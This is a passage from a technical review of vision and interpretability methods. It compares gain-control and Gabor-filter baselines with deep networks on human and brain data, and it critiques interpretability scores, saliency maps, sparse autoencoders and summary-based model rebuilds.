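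The LGN models are not strictly fixed baselines, because their parameters were fitted to human ratings. The convolutional network and the weighted VGG-16 were fitted to the same ratings, so the comparison with them is fair in that respect. The comparison with single VGG-16 layers is less fair, because those layers were not fitted to human judgements. The LGN models' success supports gain control, a close relative of divisive normalisation, but gives no direct evidence about Gabor banks, because the models have no oriented filters.

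### A later comparison of the same models

The eigen-distortion method needs two patterns for each model, and similar models can produce similar patterns. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, instead search for a single pair of patterns on which a whole set of models disagrees. For model m with matrix J_m, the sensitivity to a pattern e is d_m(e) = √(eᵀJ_m e). The method chooses e₁ and e₂ to maximise the variance across models of

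log[d_m(e₁) / d_m(e₂)]

They applied it to the four LGN models from the 2017 experiment. For each model, they scaled the two patterns until the model was equally sensitive to both. If the model matched human vision, a person should find the two equally visible. Both patterns were visible with the scaling from either the full model or the model without gain control. With the scaling from either of the two intermediate models, one pattern was obvious and the other invisible.

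Feather and colleagues consider this consistent with the earlier finding that the full model is best, but the rest of the ranking differs. The model without gain control, the least accurate of the four in 2017, looks better here than two models that had beaten every VGG-16 layer. The 2017 ranking has much better support, because Feather and colleagues judged the patterns by eye and measured no thresholds. Still, the disagreement suggests that a model's rank can depend on which distortions a test includes.

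They also compared AlexNet with ResNet-50 on 100 photographs. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured parts of the image, and ResNet-50 to changes in smooth parts. Adding an LGN model or a Gabor bank to this comparison, and measuring human thresholds for the resulting patterns, would show which network departs further from human vision and whether either improves on a simple model.

### What a fixed model's win says about a network

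A person can notice that a photograph of a car is slightly grainy and still recognise the car. Discarding the grain may help a layer support object recognition, so failing a distortion test is weak evidence against a late VGG-16 layer as a model of ventral visual cortex. The failure of the weighted combination is more informative, because it included every convolutional layer, even the early ones that retain fine detail, and the LGN models still did better.

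It is less certain why the LGN models did better. Berardino and colleagues argue that the models' structure, which is based on physiology, kept them from learning rules that work only for the rated distortions. A larger and more varied set of ratings might have done the same for the four-layer network. The experiment is good evidence that gain control helps when human ratings are limited, but it can't show that a general network would fail to learn something equivalent from more data.

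The VGG-16 result also may not hold for every trained network. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly changed which small distortions affected AlexNet and ResNet-50 most, while training on images with altered textures did not. Adversarially trained networks also had the best V1 prediction scores in comparisons by Marques and colleagues and by Pogoncheff and colleagues. They are the obvious networks to test next against human thresholds, alongside a fixed early-vision model.

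If the fixed model scores higher than the network on a tuning test, that is evidence against the claim that the network's units work like V1 cells. It isn't evidence that the network predicts later areas poorly, and the fixed model may do badly there. The result also doesn't show what the network lacks, because the two models usually differ in their filters, normalisation and parameters. Adding one of these to the network and repeating both kinds of test is more informative. When Pogoncheff and colleagues did this with tuned normalisation, the network's tuning became more realistic but its predictions became slightly worse, so normalisation can't be the only thing missing.

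## Using fixed filters to test interpretability scores

Gabor filters can also be used to test interpretability methods, because a filter's equation gives its frequency, orientation and phase. A method that fails to recover the filter's orientation, or scores it as uninterpretable, is wrong.

A good known-answer test also includes units that should score low, because an interpretability score that is high for every unit would pass a test made only of Gabor filters. Adding two Gabor filters with different orientations and stripe widths gives one such unit, which responds to two unrelated patterns. A sound score should be lower for this unit than for either filter alone.

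### Explanation methods on a bank with known filters

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested a method for finding tuning dimensions, the image properties that account for most of the variation in a group of units' responses. They built a bank of 28 Gabor filters, each seven pixels wide, to imitate the first layer of InceptionV1, an object-recognition network. They drew the frequencies at random from 0.2 to 0.3 cycles per pixel, the orientations from 0 to 90 degrees and the phases from −90 to 90 degrees. A successful method should therefore find three dimensions.

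The method runs photographs through the filters and records the 28 responses at one random position in each. An algorithm then reduces these 28 numbers to three or six components. For a series of points along each component, the method generates images that would produce the corresponding responses. A person looks through the series and decides what changes from one image to the next, such as the width of the stripes.

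Dey and colleagues compared four algorithms. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, while independent component analysis (ICA) finds components that are as statistically independent as possible. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) builds the responses by adding parts together, never subtracting them, and locally linear embedding (LLE) is designed to keep neighbouring points together.

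| Algorithm | Frequency | Orientation | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | Found | Found | Found |
| PCA | Found | Missed | Found |
| NMF | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| LLE | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The results were the same with three components and with six. Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed orientation because its components have to be at right angles to each other. Phase may have been the easiest property to find with PCA and ICA, because the two ends of each component represent opposite patterns, and swapping dark and light edges looks like a change of phase.

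If they had tried NMF only on InceptionV1, they might have concluded that the layer has no simple tuning dimensions, but the Gabor bank showed that the algorithm was the problem. They then applied PCA and ICA to InceptionV1's first two layers, where they expected seven dimensions based on other researchers' descriptions of the units. ICA found all seven in both layers, while PCA missed two in the first layer and one in the second. Those descriptions are interpretations, so ICA's success here is less certain than its success on the bank.

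The bank test also risks confirmation bias, as the researchers acknowledge, because they knew which properties to look for when they read the images. A stricter version would use raters who don't know the answers, and would include banks in which one property never varies. If every filter had the same orientation, a rater who still reported an orientation dimension would be guessing. The range of frequencies was also narrow. A filter tuned to 0.2 cycles per pixel still responds at about half strength to stripes at 0.3, so the result may not hold for a bank like that of Cadena and colleagues, whose frequencies span a factor of ten.

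### Scores that depend on labels or on similar images

Some scores would rate a Gabor filter badly because of how they define a concept. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, score units using images in which people have labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The method marks the places where a unit responds most strongly and compares them with the regions that carry each label:

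overlap = area in both / area in either

A unit counts as a detector of a concept if its overlap with that concept is high enough. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect.

A score that counts how many different labelled concepts the filters match gives no credit for a concept without a label, such as an edge tilted by 30 degrees. A Gabor filter might match the texture "striped", but that label leaves out the orientation and width of the stripes. A bank with eight orientations at each of three sizes has 24 different filters, but if they all matched "striped", the bank would score only one.

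Scores based on labelled regions also favour units that respond to whole objects. Suppose a filter responds to vertical edges, and its strongest responses to a square sign 100 pixels wide form two strips, each four pixels wide and centred on one side of the sign. Only half of each strip lies inside the sign, so the overlap is 400/10,400, or about 4%, even though the filter responds exactly as its equation specifies. Adding artificial images with labelled edges would fix the problem for Gabor filters, but not for other features that nobody thought to label.

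In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) define a unit's interpretability index as the average similarity between the five images that activate it most, which avoids a fixed list of concepts. They tried three measures of similarity: average colour, category label, and LPIPS, which compares two images using the features of a trained network.

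Klindt and colleagues checked the image-similarity measure LPIPS against an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose between two new images. A program chose the new image that was closest, according to LPIPS, to any of the nine strong ones. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, its choices predicted people's with an area under the curve (AUC) of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictions were worse in later layers.

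Edge detectors are common in early layers, so this is mildly encouraging for Gabor filters. But an AUC of 0.71 leaves a lot of disagreement, and the check tested the program's choices between two images, not the index itself. Klindt and colleagues preferred the index because the program's accuracy was often too close to perfect to distinguish units.

The top five images for a filter that detects narrow vertical stripes might include a fence, a bookshelf and a zebra, which have different colours and belong to different categories. The filter would look incoherent if scored by colour or category. It should score better on LPIPS, which compares edges, but LPIPS also compares colours and textures that the filter doesn't respond to.

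The same problem affects the paper's main result, that clusters of activity are more interpretable than single units. Images in one cluster resemble each other in many features, whereas images that activate a Gabor filter need to share only one. The clusters' higher index may therefore reflect how much their images have in common, not how easy the clusters are to describe. Klindt and colleagues also found higher scores for clusters in untrained networks, so the advantage doesn't depend on learned features. Computing the index for a Gabor bank and for clusters of its responses would help test whether the index measures ease of description. Every filter has a short, exact description, so if the clusters scored higher, the index would be measuring something else.

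### Explanations that look right without the model

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly influenced a network's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) compares such maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks the outlines in an image without using the network at all. The two can look very similar. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the network used the bird to make its decision, but the edge detector would draw the same outline for any network.

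"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether a saliency map depends on the model by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones. If the map barely changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

A whole Gabor bank is a poor test case for saliency maps because outlines are a reasonable explanation of its responses, so a method that draws outlines for every model would pass. A single vertical filter is a stricter test. The map for its response to a door should include the two sides of the frame but not the top, whereas an ordinary edge detector would mark all three.

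### Sparse autoencoders against random features

Researchers have since made similar comparisons for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking up a layer's activity into understandable parts. A sparse autoencoder approximates the layer's activations x as a weighted sum of directions d from a large set:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

An encoder computes the z's, most of which are zero for any given input, and a decoder stores the directions. Researchers hope that each z, or unit, responds to one feature that a person can name. They usually score a unit by having a language model describe the inputs that activate it, then use that description to try to predict which other inputs will activate it. Most tests so far have been run on language models rather than vision models.

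In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model a fresh random input each time a word occurred, so no word had a consistent pattern. The control's interpretability scores were close to chance, while the random copies' scores were much closer to those of the trained models. Scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random copies scored lower in the smallest models.

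The high scores for random networks may have been accurate. Units in these networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while units in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. "Responds to this word" can be an accurate description of a simple unit, just as "responds to vertical edges" is for a Gabor filter. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract a feature is, as well as routinely comparing scores with those from random networks.

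Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions occurred far more often than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features.

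They then tested sparse autoencoders on real language models, fixing some of the autoencoders' parts at random values. One version fixed the decoder directions, and another fixed the encoder weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, training could adjust the decoder directions but had to keep each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing tests whether one unit can identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Editing tests whether changing selected units alters one fact in the model's output without altering others.

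| Version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Descriptions of the soft-frozen version's units had an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues overstate the result when they say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Across several layers and models, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

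The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to it. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn. When the encoder was frozen, which is closer to using fixed features, only about 30% of the units scored above 0.7 for their descriptions.

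In the probing test, where chance is 0.50, the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained version's gain over chance. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with 73,728 units to choose from, some will separate the examples of almost any concept by luck. A probing score therefore needs to be compared with the score from an equally large set of random features.

A small comparison on images covered four layers of CLIP, using photographs that activated units from trained and random autoencoders to different degrees. Some trained units in two of the layers represented clearer concepts, while many in the other two were ambiguous. The comparison has no numerical score, so it gives only a rough indication of how the language results apply to vision. A more decisive test would be to train a sparse autoencoder on a Gabor bank's responses to images made of a few known edges, then check how many of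 those edges it recovers.

A Gabor bank would also be useful when researchers interpret autoencoder units by matching them to brain areas. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) paired each voxel in the visual cortex with the unit whose responses to the same photographs were most similar. The highest similarity was 0.76, and the average over voxels and people was 0.24. Chance can't explain these values, since with 9,000 photographs the best of 100,000 unrelated units would reach only about 0.05. But chance is a very weak baseline, and a Gabor bank would provide a stricter one. If the best-matching Gabor filters did just as well in V1, there would be little reason to credit the autoencoder's match there to features the network had learned.

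### Rebuilding a model from its description

Another way to test a description is to use it as instructions. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta and colleagues did this with their AI agent's program for predicting responses in visual cortex. A language model read the code and summarised it in 185 words. Four new sessions of the same language model each wrote a program from the summary and a statement of the task. Mehta and colleagues then fitted a new readout to each program.

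The rebuilt programs had an average correlation of 0.451 with the brain responses, 92% of the original's 0.488. A normalised Gabor bank scored 0.430 on the same data, so the rebuilds kept only 37% of the original's gain over the bank (the baseline-corrected score, with the original as the best model). Almost any competent description of a model of early vision would mention oriented filters and normalisation, so the 37% better reflects how much else the summary conveyed than the 92% does.

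That figure depends on the wording of the summary. Mehta and colleagues had the language model describe the final program again. Two rebuilds from the new description scored 0.456 and 0.470, or about 45% and 69% of the gain. All of these rebuilds beat the Gabor bank, but a precise percentage from one summary would be misleading.

They also rebuilt earlier versions of the program. Rebuilds of the version from iteration 87 kept 98% of its score and roughly three-quarters of its gain over the Gabor bank. The original program continued to improve after that, but rebuilds of the later versions never scored above 0.470. The later improvements were many small details, which are hard to fit into 200 words.

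Rebuilds of the first version, the random projection of the pixels, reproduced its score exactly, even though none of its features means anything to a person. The test therefore measures whether a short text can specify how to build a model, and a model can pass without having understandable features. A normalised Gabor bank would be a useful companion case because a short text can specify how to build it and its features are understandable.

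### Comparing predictions without the Gabor part

Models with equal scores can make different predictions, so Mehta and colleagues also correlated the original's predicted responses to 1,492 images with each rebuild's, for every voxel. The correlations were 0.86 to 0.88, but the original's predictions also correlated at 0.80 with the normalised Gabor bank's, so much of this agreement could come from edges alone.

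To remove the shared part, they used linear regression to predict each model's output from the Gabor bank's output, voxel by voxel, and kept only the remainder. If models a and b have a correlation of r_ab with each other, and r_ag and r_bg with the Gabor bank, the correlation between their remainders is

(r_ab − r_ag · r_bg) / √((1 − r_ag²)(1 − r_bg²))

If two models each correlate at 0.80 with the Gabor bank and agree on nothing else, they will still correlate at 0.64 with each other. Their partial correlation, controlling for the bank, is then zero. If they instead correlated at 0.87 with each other, their partial correlation would be (0.87 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.64.

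The next table compares the rebuilds with the second convolutional layer of AlexNet, which is slightly more accurate (0.461). Each number is a correlation with the original program.

| What is compared | Rebuilds | AlexNet layer |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Predictions without the Gabor part | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.50 |
| The same, in the best-predicted tenth of voxels | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.57 |
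| Gain over the Gabor bank, across voxels | 0.61 to 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy, across voxels | 0.96 or above | 0.96 or above |

The second row is the best evidence that the summary conveyed something specific to the original. In all five people, every rebuild agreed with the original more closely than AlexNet did. The rebuilds agreed even more closely with each other, at 0.77 to 0.83, so they must share something that the original lacks. The same language model wrote all of them and probably filled gaps in the summary in similar ways. Rebuilds by different language models or human programmers would show how much of the agreement came from the summary.

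The last two rows don't favour the rebuilds. The voxels where the original improved most on the Gabor bank matched the rebuilds' no better than they matched AlexNet's. The pattern of accuracy across voxels was nearly identical for every pair of models, probably because some voxels are much noisier than others. A high correlation between two such patterns is therefore very little evidence that the models work alike.

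Another check tested whether the predictions could identify which version of the program a rebuild came from. On average, the rebuilds correlated at 0.895 with their own original and at 0.877 with other versions from the same search. Only three of the seven later versions correlated most strongly with their own rebuilds. The descriptions distinguished the program from classical models and AlexNet, but could barely tell its versions apart.

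In a separate experiment on brain responses to sound, Mehta and colleagues added a control that gave the language model the task but no description. Predictions from rebuilds based on a description correlated at 0.63 with the original's, compared with 0.50 for the controls. The control measures how much the language model would have written without the description. For visual cortex that could be a great deal, because Gabor filters and normalisation are the textbook account.

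### Readable features and an unreadable fit

It can be hard to tell which features a prediction depends on, even when every feature has a known formula. Mehta and colleagues grouped the program's features into 14 computations, including Gabor energy, contour curvature, "surface geometry" (which sorts local shading into shapes such as pits and ridges) and "channel correlations" (which measure how often pairs of features occur together).

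The prediction ŷ for a voxel is the sum of 14 parts, one per computation. The correlation between ŷ and the measured response y can be divided in the same way:

contribution of computation c = cov(ŷ_c, y) / (σ_ŷ σ_y)

Here ŷ_c is the part of the prediction from computation c, cov is the covariance, and σ_ŷ and σ_y are the standard deviations of the prediction and the response. The 14 contributions add up exactly to the correlation, so each can be expressed as a share of the total. Mehta and colleagues also removed each computation in turn, refitted the readout, and measured how much of the squared correlation was lost. The two methods can rank the computations in opposite orders, as they do in V1 and the fusiform face area (FFA).

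| Computation | Area | Share of the correlation | Squared correlation lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface geometry, local average | V1 | 38% | 1.5% |
| Gabor energy, local average | V1 | about 10% | 2.0% |
| Contour curvature | FFA | 15% | 0.8% |
| Channel correlations | FFA | about 10% | 4.9% |

In V1, the surface-shape computation has a far larger share than the edge computation, but removing either does little harm because the other 13 can largely compensate. The losses in V1 are too close to rank with confidence, while the difference in the FFA is much clearer.

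The unique losses from all 14 computations sum to a small share of the squared correlation. The share that is not unique to any one computation ranges from 88% in the FFA to 96% in V1. The model of responses to sound has the same problem, with 87% of its explained variance not unique to any one family of features.

Scaling makes the shares even less reliable. Suppose two computations produce the same signal, but one produces it at three times the size. Ridge regression favours the larger copy, and the copies' contributions are in the ratio of their squared sizes, 9 to 1. The larger copy therefore gets 90% of the credit, although both carry identical information and removing either would barely affect the prediction. Mehta and colleagues' program scales its groups of features differently, and they note that a share describes which features the readout uses, not which are necessary.

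Removing one computation at a time has the opposite weakness, since two identical computations would both look useless. Removing related computations together, such as all those based on Gabor energy, would show whether the prediction depends on that kind of information.

The image generated to maximise the predicted response of the fusiform face area (FFA) was a skin-coloured blob in the centre. Its predicted response was 9.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 2.5 for the best photographs. The image shows which direction increases the readout's output, but the model's predictions have not been shown to be accurate that far outside the range of real photographs.

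With a plain Gabor bank too, ridge regression spreads the weight over overlapping filters, so the largest weight in a fitted readout doesn't reliably identify a neuron's preferred orientation. A safer method is to show gratings to the fitted model and plot its predicted response against orientation. This curve depends only on the total prediction, not on how the regression divides the weight between overlapping filters.
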